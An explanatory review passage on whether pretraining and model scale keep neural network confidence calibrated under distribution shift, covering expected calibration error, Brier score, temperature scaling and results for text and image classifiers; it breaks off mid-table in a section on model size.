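# Whether pretraining and scale keep model confidence calibrated under distribution shift

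## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model attaches to its answers match the rate at which those answers are correct. Rain forecasts of 70% are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days that receive them. The same standard applies to software that sorts photographs, examines tissue slides or answers questions in text. Calibration matters most where people act on the probability as well as the answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes an image to a physician whenever its confidence is low, which means that its confident mistakes are not reviewed.

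Models often encounter data that differ from their training data, a situation called distribution shift. In a large 2019 comparison of methods for improving calibration, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration usually worsens under shift. Several later studies report that it worsens less in models that are large or were pretrained on a large general dataset.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The model's answer is the option with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. The model is overconfident if only 65 are correct and underconfident if 95 are. Calibration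 is a property of groups of predictions, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. This definition covers only the probability of the chosen answer. A stricter definition also covers the probabilities of the other options, but most studies of neural networks use the weaker one.

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping predictions into confidence bins and plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and an overconfident model falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few examples.

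The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy and weights each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$. The terms acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence within the bin. Ten invented predictions show the arithmetic:

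| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.52, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 | 3 of 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model's confidence was close to 100% but a quarter of its answers were wrong.

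ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy over all predictions, shows which of the two dominates. In the example, mean confidence is 0.77 and accuracy is 0.70, so the signed gap is +7 points. This is smaller than the ECE because the underconfident middle bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other bins.

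The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Merging the two lower bins in the example lowers it from 11 points to 9, even though the predictions are the same. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, used 10, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Comparing two models within one study is therefore safer than comparing ECE values across studies.

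There is a deeper limitation, which is that a model can have a perfect ECE and be useless. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the point with rain: a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every single day is calibrated, but nobody can plan around the forecast. The Brier score, which goes back to Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), a paper from the U.S. Weather Bureau, penalises this. For one prediction it is

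$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{j} (y_j - p_j)^2$$

where $p_j$ is the probability given to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Researchers average it over all predictions, and lower is better.

On a task with two equally common answers, a model that always gives 50% to each has a Brier score of 0.50. A model that always gives 90% to its chosen answer, and is right 90% of the time, has a score of 0.18. Both have an ECE of zero. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives the average Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes, and uncertainty depends only on how common each outcome is. A more accurate model normally discriminates better, which lowers its score even when its calibration is no better. The Brier score guards against rewarding vague predictions,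 but a pretrained model with a lower score on unfamiliar data may be more accurate without being better calibrated.

### Changing a model's confidence

Developers can adjust confidence after training or during it. The standard adjustment after training is temperature scaling. A neural network first produces a raw score for each option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before that step:

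$$\text{softmax}(z/T)_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the logits for three options are 4, 2 and 1. With $T = 1$, which leaves the model unchanged, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. With $T = 2$ they become 63%, 23% and 14%. With $T = 0.5$ the top option rises to 98%. The options stay in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits leaves the model's answers unchanged.

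To find $T$, developers run the trained model on labelled examples held out from training and pick the value that minimises the average negative log probability of the right answers. This search is easy because $T$ is a single number. The method goes wrong if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, because the best $T$ then shrinks towards zero and confidence climbs to 100%. Mattei and Loureiro regard this as a real danger when the held-out set is small.

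Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same source, so the procedure can fail under shift. A temperature that corrects a model's overconfidence on slides from one hospital may be too low or too high for slides from another.

Label smoothing changes the targets used during training. In ordinary training on a three-way task, the target for an example of the first class is [1, 0, 0], so the model can always reduce its loss by moving its confidence in that class closer to 100%. Label smoothing replaces this target with, in Desai and Durrett's example, [0.9, 0.05, 0.05]. Raising confidence above 90% then increases the loss even when the answer is right. Some studies, including Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, spread the removed 0.1 over all classes, including the right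 one, which gives roughly [0.933, 0.033, 0.033]. Unlike temperature scaling, label smoothing changes what the network learns, so it can change the answers as well as the confidence.

### Kinds of distribution shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines distribution shift as any difference between the training and test distributions. This definition is broad, and the studies of calibration use several quite different kinds of data.

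Corrupted images are the most common test of distribution shift in computer vision. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset made by applying 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object categories. Each type has five levels of severity, so researchers can increase the shift in steps while the objects, and so the right answers, stay the same.

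Shifts to a new hospital or country are closer to what happens in practice. One WILDS dataset contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in patches from a hospital absent from the training data. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the variation comes mainly from differences in how laboratories stain their slides. In another WILDS dataset, the task is to estimate household wealth from satellite images of countries that are not in the training data. Koh and colleagues warn that success on one kind of shift need not transfer to another, so a model that performs well on corrupted images can still fail on images from a different dataset.

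In text, distribution shift can take the form of a change of genre. Many experiments use natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The older SNLI dataset takes its first sentences only from image captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which covers ten genres but includes only five in its training set. The other five, which include fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission, appear only in the development and test data. The paper's strongest model got 72.3% right on the familiar genres, 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones and only 60.7% on SNLI's captions. Knowing only that a genre is new is therefore not enough to tell whether the shift is severe or negligible.

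Some datasets consist of examples that researchers designed to be hard. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models use a shortcut, answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. They generated sentence pairs on which this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they tested had done well on MultiNLI, but on these pairs most of the accuracies were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. The pairs are also a harsh test of confidence, because their plain vocabulary and short sentences give no surface sign that they are unfamiliar.

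The difficulty of a test set built from model errors depends partly on which model made them. ImageNet-A, for instance, contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and other models may classify them more accurately.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and chat models

Pretraining is training on a large general dataset, such as a body of text or hundreds of millions of photographs, before training on the task of interest. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the task, such as labelled tissue slides. A model trained from scratch skips pretraining and learns the task starting from random weights. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) or the amount of pretraining data. The two often grow together, so it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement.

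Large language models can be base models or chat models. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Developers turn it into a chat model, the kind the public uses, through post-training. They train it on examples of instructions and good responses, on people's preferences between responses, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. A fine-tuned classifier differs somewhat from both because it has seen many labelled examples of exactly the task on which researchers test it, so evidence from classifiers applies to language models only with some care.

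### The 2017 finding on large networks

Guo and colleagues' paper made the question of scale pressing. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks were well calibrated on tasks with two possible answers. Guo and colleagues compared an old design with a modern one on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.9 points. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified only 27.8% but was much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 16.5 points, nearly all of it due to overconfidence.

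Two networks of different design and era differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also varied one factor at a time. ECE rose substantially as ResNets became deeper at a fixed width, and as they became wider at a fixed depth. It was also higher with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and that a larger network has more capacity to do so. They observed test accuracy improving during a stretch of training in which the probabilities were getting worse, but they did not claim that size causes miscalibration.

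The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories, where LeNet had an ECE of 3.0 points and the 110-layer ResNet 4.6. The miscalibration was also easy to correct. The ResNet's confidence was too high across the board, so temperature scaling could lower it with one fitted number. This reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 1.3 points, below the 2.0 that LeNet reached with the same treatment.

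Many readers concluded that bigger and more accurate networks are worse calibrated. There is good support for this in the networks of 2017, but Guo and colleagues' experiments did not address pretraining or shift. They tested on data from the same source as the training data and trained most of their networks from scratch. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on two datasets, of birds and cars, but reported no versions trained from scratch for comparison. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues reported that the trend might not continue in newer image models. The following sections cover whether it still holds for pretrained models and on shifted data.

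## How calibration error grows when the data change

Calibration usually gets worse under distribution shift because accuracy falls further than confidence does. The signed gap makes this precise. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy, $c$ its mean confidence and $g = c - a$ its signed gap. Suppose that between in-distribution data (test data from the same source as the training data) and shifted data, accuracy falls by $\Delta a$ and mean confidence falls by $\Delta c$. Then

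$$g_{\text{shifted}} = (c_{\text{in}} - \Delta c) - (a_{\text{in}} - \Delta a) = g_{\text{in}} + \Delta a - \Delta c$$

The gap between confidence and accuracy on shifted data is the gap on in-distribution data, plus the fall in accuracy, minus the fall in confidence. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any two datasets. If accuracy or confidence rises, its fall is negative.

The signed gap also puts a lower limit on the ECE. It is the weighted average of the gaps in the separate bins, while the ECE averages the sizes of those gaps and ignores their signs:

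$$|g| = \left|\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\right| \;\le\; \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

The two sides are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin, because then the bins' errors don't cancel. If a model is overconfident in every bin on both datasets, its ECE rises by exactly $\Delta a - \Delta c$.

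### A fine-tuned T5 model on three datasets

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned T5, a pretrained text model, on the inference dataset MultiNLI (MNLI for short). They then tested it on two harder datasets. HANS contains the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues designed to defeat a word-overlap shortcut. ANLI is an adversarial dataset that people built over three rounds with a model in the loop. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

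| Test data | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.50 | 94.85 | +8.35 | 8.35 | 96.53 | 84.12 |
| HANS | 55.06 | 92.36 | +37.30 | 37.30 | 94.04 | 90.30 |
| ANLI | 31.31 | 85.58 | +54.27 | 54.27 | 83.78 | 86.41 |

From MNLI to HANS, T5's accuracy fell by 31.44 points but its confidence fell by only 2.49, so the gap (confidence minus accuracy) grew from 8.35 to 37.30 points. On ANLI, accuracy was 55.19 points lower than on MNLI and confidence was 9.27 lower, which widened the gap to 54.27. The gap equals the expected calibration error (ECE) on all three datasets, so T5's miscalibration was essentially all overconfidence.

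Published numbers can also be checked against the lower limit, since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. For RoBERTa, another text model, the same paper gives an accuracy of 85.90%, a mean confidence of 96.24% and an ECE of 9.50 points on MNLI. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 10.34 points, which is more than the ECE, so these figures can't all come from the same predictions and the usual formula. The T5 figures are consistent with the limit.

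*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) gives a second formula for the gap, which shows where T5's gap came from. The gap equals the share of wrong answers times the average confidence in them, minus the share of right answers times the average doubt about them (100% minus confidence). On MNLI this is 0.135 × 84.12 − 0.865 × 3.47, or 8.35. On HANS, T5's average confidence in a wrong answer was only six points higher, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

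Question difficulty can also produce this pattern. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to state how likely their answers were to be right. On average, the models stated 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, an effect psychologists have long known in people. One task was to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability of being right was 9.6%. A simple explanation is that difficulty directly affects accuracy but is only loosely related to confidence.

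A shift towards easier data need not harm calibration. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on Dynasent, a difficult dataset for classifying text as positive or negative, and tested it on an easier one called DSC. Accuracy rose by 11.55 points and confidence by 7.57, so the signed gap shrank from 8.38 to 4.40. On a second easier dataset, of Amazon reviews, accuracy and confidence rose by similar amounts and the ECE barely changed. Calibration results under shift therefore depend heavily on how hard the new data are.

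The fall in confidence gives some information about the fall in accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, used it to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers on new data without labels. Assuming that the two falls are equal works only if the signed gap stays constant. For T5 on HANS, this assumption would predict an accuracy loss of 2.49 points, compared with the actual loss of 31.44. But Guillory and colleagues fitted a regression between the two falls on artificial shifts, and this reduced the error of their accuracy estimates on natural shifts by almost half compared with other methods.

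### Three ways to limit the damage

Each term in the formula is a route by which pretraining or scale could keep the gap small. Accuracy could fall less, confidence could fall more, or the model could start out underconfident. In this invented example, three models reach the same gap by different routes:

| Model | In-distribution accuracy / confidence | Shifted accuracy / confidence | Shifted gap |
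|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85 / 90 | 65 / 85 | +20 |
| Accuracy falls less | 85 / 90 | 75 / 85 | +10 |
| Confidence falls more | 85 / 90 | 65 / 75 | +10 |
| Starts underconfident | 85 / 80 | 65 / 75 | +10 |

The last two models are identical on the shifted data and differ only in their in-distribution figures, so they would look the same in a study that reports calibration on shifted data alone. The difference matters in practice because confidence that falls more when accuracy drops is changing with the data, whereas an underconfident model has the same low bias everywhere, which happens to suit a certain amount of shift. A smaller fall in accuracy is also valuable, but it doesn't mean that the model's confidence is a better sign of when accuracy has dropped.

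Researchers can separate the three routes using only accuracy and mean confidence on both datasets. Temperature scaling provides a further test. If researchers fit the temperature on in-distribution data, every model starts with a gap close to zero, and an advantage that came only from underconfidence should largely disappear. Scaling also changes how far confidence falls (for T5 on HANS, the drop grows from 2.49 points to 5.23), so researchers should compare scaled models only with other scaled models.

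Label smoothing lowered the gap that T5 started with. T5 fine-tuned with label smoothing had a signed gap of −0.66 on MNLI and +26.80 on HANS. Its gap on HANS was 10.5 points lower than the ordinary T5's, but it was already 9.0 points lower on MNLI.

The other two routes appear in work on image classifiers by Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained models to recognise 25 broad categories, such as dogs and big cats, and tested them on kinds of dog or big cat that were absent from the training data. They compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet:

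| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Fall in confidence | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in ECE | 19.2 | 12.8 |

Accuracy fell by 19.1 points more than confidence in the first model and by 13.5 points more in the second. Of that 5.6-point difference, 3.3 points came from confidence falling more in the second model and 2.3 from accuracy falling less. Pretraining therefore helped mainly by making confidence fall more under the shift, though most of the gap remained. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because Su and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only a final layer on top. However, when they tested that procedure separately on other datasets, it changed a ResNet-50's result by less than half a point.

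More varied training data worked differently, limiting the rise in ECE only by limiting the fall in accuracy. Su and colleagues held the number of training images per category fixed and raised the number of subtypes in each category from one to four. ECE then rose by 22.6 points instead of 30.6, and accuracy fell by 40.0 points instead of 53.7. Because accuracy improved by more than ECE did, confidence must have fallen somewhat less with four subtypes than with one.

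How far confidence falls also depends on the kind of shift. Su and colleagues corrupted images of familiar subtypes until a ResNet-50 trained from scratch lost as much accuracy as it did on new subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, its confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 points on new subtypes. Pretraining made this difference much smaller, partly by making confidence less responsive to corruption. For each point of accuracy lost, the pretrained model's confidence fell by 0.56 points under corruption, compared with 0.76 for the model trained from scratch, and by 0.52 points on new subtypes, compared with 0.37. Pretraining may therefore help under one kind of shift but give no benefit, or do harm, under another.

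### Problems with measuring ECE

The ECE is an estimate, and its errors can look like real differences between models. Wide bins can hide miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident predictions within a bin cancel out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that grouping predictions into bins can never raise the true calibration error, and gives an example in which using two bins reduces an error of 50 points almost to zero.

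Small samples inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy observed in a bin will differ a little from its confidence by chance, and the ECE includes these differences. In a bin of 100 predictions, the chance difference averages about 4.0 points if the true accuracy is 50%, and about 2.4 points if it is 90%. A less accurate model can therefore appear worse calibrated than a more accurate one even when both are perfectly calibrated.

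Minderer and colleagues derived this bias for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. In a bin with $n_i$ predictions, it is

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[\text{correct}] + \text{Var}[\text{confidence}] - 2\,\text{Cov}[\text{correct}, \text{confidence}]\bigr)$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is largest when accuracy is 50% and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The last term lowers the bias for models whose confidence is higher on the answers they get right, which is typical of accurate models. More bins mean fewer predictions in each, and so more bias.

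The number of bins used to estimate expected calibration error (ECE) can reverse a conclusion about scale. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for a set of pretrained ResNets after temperature scaling. The points lay close to a straight line, which sloped up or down depending on the number of bins. The bias in estimated ECE grows with the number of bins and is larger for less accurate models, so using many bins favours the conclusion that more accurate models are better calibrated.

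Estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) are more biased upward on shifted data, because accuracy often falls towards 50% and the test sets may be small. Some of a reported rise in ECE may therefore be bias, and a pretrained model may seem better calibrated simply because it is more accurate. The bias matters most when the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are small. It can't explain a result like T5's 54 points on ANLI, where chance errors are tiny compared with the real gap and mostly average out.

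A model that has learned nothing useful can still have a low ECE. For example, a model that guessed at random among ANLI's three answers, with a confidence of one third each time, would have an ECE near zero, but it would be right only about as often as T5, whose ECE was 54 points. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, therefore advise comparing ECE mainly among models with high accuracy.

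A model can have a low average calibration error and still be highly confident in its wrong answers. Temperature scaling reduced T5's ECE on MNLI from 8.35 to 2.75 points, yet its average confidence in wrong answers was still 74%. Chen and colleagues report this quantity separately and find that it rises with both scale and pretraining. However, it does not strictly measure calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On ANLI, T5 was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

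Su and colleagues measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the 25 categories, this probability fell from 0.93 on familiar subtypes to 0.78 on new ones. Rescaling that keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence cannot reverse this drop, even if it brings the ECE close to zero.

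### Remedies

Several methods reduce the bias of the ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the usual estimate overstates the binned error by different amounts for different models, and proposes subtracting an estimate of this bias. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number of bins grows with sample size. A test set of a few hundred examples therefore needs fewer bins than ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

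The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood are computed without bins. Temperature scaling minimises the negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Su and colleagues found that both scores got worse on new subtypes in all 22 combinations of model and dataset they tested. Accuracy also fell in all 22, and a fall in accuracy normally worsens both scores by itself, so this result is limited evidence of a loss of calibration.

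Minderer and colleagues dealt with this by removing the part of each score that accuracy predicts. They fitted a straight line to the scores against error rate across their models, then compared the models' residuals, which are their distances above or below the line. A model with a negative residual has a better score than its accuracy predicts. The differences between architecture families were much the same by this measure as by ECE, which makes it less likely that binning produced them. A residual depends on which other models are compared, so it can't serve as an absolute measure of calibration.

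The simplest remedy is to report the signed gap next to the ECE. The gap needs no bins and has no bias from small samples, but it can look too good because opposite errors cancel. The label-smoothed T5, for example, had a gap of only −0.66 points on MNLI but an ECE of 3.41. *V-ECE* (2026) divides calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. For a binned ECE, both parts can be calculated from the published figures. The overconfident part is half the sum of the ECE and the signed gap, and the underconfident part is half their difference. For the label-smoothed T5, they are about 1.4 and 2.0 points.

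## Pretraining and model size in text classifiers

The main evidence that pretraining protects calibration in text comes from an experiment by Desai and Durrett, who compared two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, with two older and much smaller models, Decomposable Attention (DA) and ESIM. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, networks in which the representation of each word draws on all the other words in the text. Their developers pretrained them by hiding words in a large body of text and training the network to fill them in. DA and ESIM are designed to compare two sentences and had no such pretraining.

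Desai and Durrett trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on a second dataset for the same task. For inference, they trained on SNLI's image captions and tested on the genres of MNLI. For paraphrase detection, they trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP) and tested on pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB). In the third task, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options. The training data there was SWAG, and the shifted data was HellaSWAG, an adversarial version that exploits the biases of pretrained models. All figures are averages over five training runs:

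| Task | Model | ECE, shifted | ECE, in-distribution | Accuracy, shifted | Accuracy, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | DA | 8.79 | 1.02 | 57.12 | 84.63 |
| | ESIM | 12.78 | 1.33 | 60.91 | 88.32 |
| | BERT | 7.03 | 2.54 | 73.52 | 90.04 |
| | RoBERTa | 3.62 | 1.93 | 78.79 | 91.23 |
| QQP to TwitterPPDB | DA | 9.79 | 3.37 | 83.36 | 85.85 |
| | ESIM | 8.38 | 3.65 | 84.00 | 87.75 |
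| | BERT | 8.51 | 2.71 | 87.63 | 90.27 |
| | RoBERTa | 9.55 | 2.33 | 86.72 | 91.11 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | DA | 40.37 | 5.98 | 32.48 | 46.80 |
| | ESIM | 19.57 | 7.01 | 32.08 | 52.09 |
| | BERT | 12.62 | 2.49 | 34.48 | 79.40 |
| | RoBERTa | 11.93 | 1.76 | 41.68 | 82.45 |

The paper's main claim is that pretrained models have up to 3.5 times lower calibration error on shifted data. This figure compares ESIM's 12.78 points on MNLI with RoBERTa's 3.62, the most favourable pairing on that dataset. The gap between BERT (7.03) and DA (8.79) is much smaller. On TwitterPPDB, the pretrained models have no clear advantage. ESIM has the lowest ECE of the four models, and RoBERTa's is more than a point higher.

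### What produced the differences

The three tasks give different results partly because accuracy and confidence changed differently in each. RoBERTa was better calibrated than ESIM on MNLI because its accuracy fell less, dropping 12.4 points from SNLI while ESIM's dropped 27.4. That 15-point difference is larger than the 9.2-point difference in their ECE on MNLI, so if both models were overconfident on MNLI, RoBERTa's confidence fell less than ESIM's. Underconfidence on SNLI can't explain much of RoBERTa's advantage, since both models had an ECE below 2 points there.

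HellaSWAG shows nearly the opposite pattern. BERT's accuracy fell from 79.4% on SWAG to 34.5% on HellaSWAG, where guessing would give 25%, but its confidence fell by most of that amount too. Because ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, BERT's mean confidence must have been at least 76.9% on SWAG and at most 47.1% on HellaSWAG, a fall of about 30 points or more. ESIM's accuracy fell by only 20 points, and its confidence by no more than about 7 if it was overconfident throughout. Calibration worsened by similar amounts in the two models, with ECE rising by 10.1 points for BERT and 12.6 for ESIM, so most of BERT's calibration advantage over ESIM on HellaSWAG was already present on SWAG. DA had about the same accuracy as ESIM on HellaSWAG but twice the ECE, so two models without transformer pretraining differed more from each other in ECE than ESIM did from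 BERT.

On TwitterPPDB, accuracy fell by less than 5 points in every model, and ECE rose by more than accuracy fell. For an overconfident model, this can happen only if mean confidence goes up. BERT and RoBERTa seem to have been overconfident on the tweets, since their best-fitting temperatures were 2.91 and 2.79, compared with 1.34 and 1.39 on QQP. If so, both models became more confident on the tweets while becoming slightly less accurate. Pretraining had little accuracy loss to prevent, and it did not stop confidence from rising.

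The models differ in more than pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa have about 110 million parameters, while ESIM has 4 million and DA has 382,000. The models also differ in architecture and in accuracy on familiar data, especially on SWAG. DA and ESIM also use some pretraining, because their inputs are GloVe word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words and are learned beforehand from a large collection of text. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, put GloVe's training text at roughly 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT. Desai and Durrett therefore compare large networks that were pretrained as a whole with small ones in which only the input word vectors were pretrained.

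Comparing BERT with RoBERTa isolates the effect of pretraining better, because the two models are close in size and design and differ mainly in their pretraining. RoBERTa had a larger corpus, more training steps and a different scheme for hiding words. Its ECE was about half of BERT's on MNLI, both before temperature scaling (3.62 against 7.03) and after it (1.46 against 3.61). Its ECE was less than a point lower than BERT's on HellaSWAG and a point higher on TwitterPPDB. More pretraining helped calibration substantially on only one of the three datasets, although RoBERTa's accuracy fell about 4 points less than BERT's on both MNLI and HellaSWAG.

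Pretraining on a larger corpus does not guarantee good calibration under shift. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, compared five pretrained transformers of similar size. BERT, which had the smallest corpus at 16 gigabytes, had the highest ECE on in-distribution data. RoBERTa, ELECTRA and XLNet each had 161 gigabytes. ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another model has replaced, had the lowest or close to the lowest ECE throughout. XLNet, which learns to predict words in shuffled order, had the largest increase in ECE under shift. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the training objective explains these differences, but they could not pretrain models to test this.

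### Confidence on unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, often cited alongside Desai and Durrett's as evidence for pretraining, mostly concerns accuracy and doesn't report calibration error. The team tested thirteen models on seven datasets and found that pretrained transformers usually lost less accuracy under shift than older models did. When models were trained on long IMDb film reviews and tested on the short expert reviews of SST-2, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 63.7% for an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time) and from 91.8% to 87.6% for BERT. By the formula for the signed gap, a smaller fall in accuracy should help calibration, but only if confidence doesn't also fall less.

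The paper does include one test of confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to classify SST-2 reviews as positive or negative, then gave them text from five unrelated sources, such as newsgroup posts and news translations. They measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar text received lower confidence than a randomly chosen film review. A model whose confidence took no notice of the change would score 50%:

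| Model | Average over five sources | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (word counts only) | 54.2 | 17 |
| LSTM on word2vec word vectors | 49.3 | 44 |
| Convolutional network on GloVe vectors | 72.5 | 64 |
| BERT-base | 88.1 | 83 |
| BERT-large | 88.4 | 87 |
| RoBERTa | 88.7 | 90 |

The bag-of-words model was usually more confident about newsgroup posts than about the reviews it was trained to classify, while the pretrained models were nearly always less confident about the posts. Initial underconfidence can't explain this result, because temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the confidences in a two-class task. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis that compares LSTMs with versions of BERT, also finds that LSTMs' uncertainty doesn't reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar data, and that BERT models generally have lower calibration error.

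However, lowering confidence on unfamiliar text is a much weaker requirement than calibration. A model whose confidence fell from 99% to 98% on every unfamiliar text would get a perfect score on this test. Chen and colleagues measured the size of the drop in a similar experiment. Their T5 model, fine-tuned on SST-2, had a mean confidence of 98.0% on film reviews, 93.4% on sentences from novels and 84.5% on strings of random words. RoBERTa's figures were 98.3%, 94.9% and 96.3%, so it was more confident about random words than about sentences from novels. Neither experiment can measure calibration error, because a random string has no correct sentiment, but 96% confidence in the sentiment of such a string is hard to defend.

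The level of confidence also depends on the task. After fine-tuning on Yahoo questions, which have ten topics, T5's confidence fell from 82.8% on familiar questions to 47.6% on sentences from novels. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the training data. The number of classes probably matters too, because the lowest possible confidence is 50% with two classes and 10% with ten.

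### Size with the same pretraining

Desai and Durrett's large models were also their pretrained models, so their experiment can't show what size contributes. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, held pretraining fixed. They used a family of BERT models with the same training data and type of architecture but different numbers of layers and different widths, from 4 million to 110 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model on SNLI and tested it on MNLI, and did the same with QQP and TwitterPPDB:

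| Layers / width | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy | SNLI ECE | MNLI ECE | MNLI ECE after temperature scaling | TwitterPPDB ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 128 | 82.05 | 47.73 | 2.61 | 19.64 | 18.34 | 8.89 |
| 4 / 256 | 86.67 | 56.57 | 3.64 | 15.61 | 12.92 | 10.03 |
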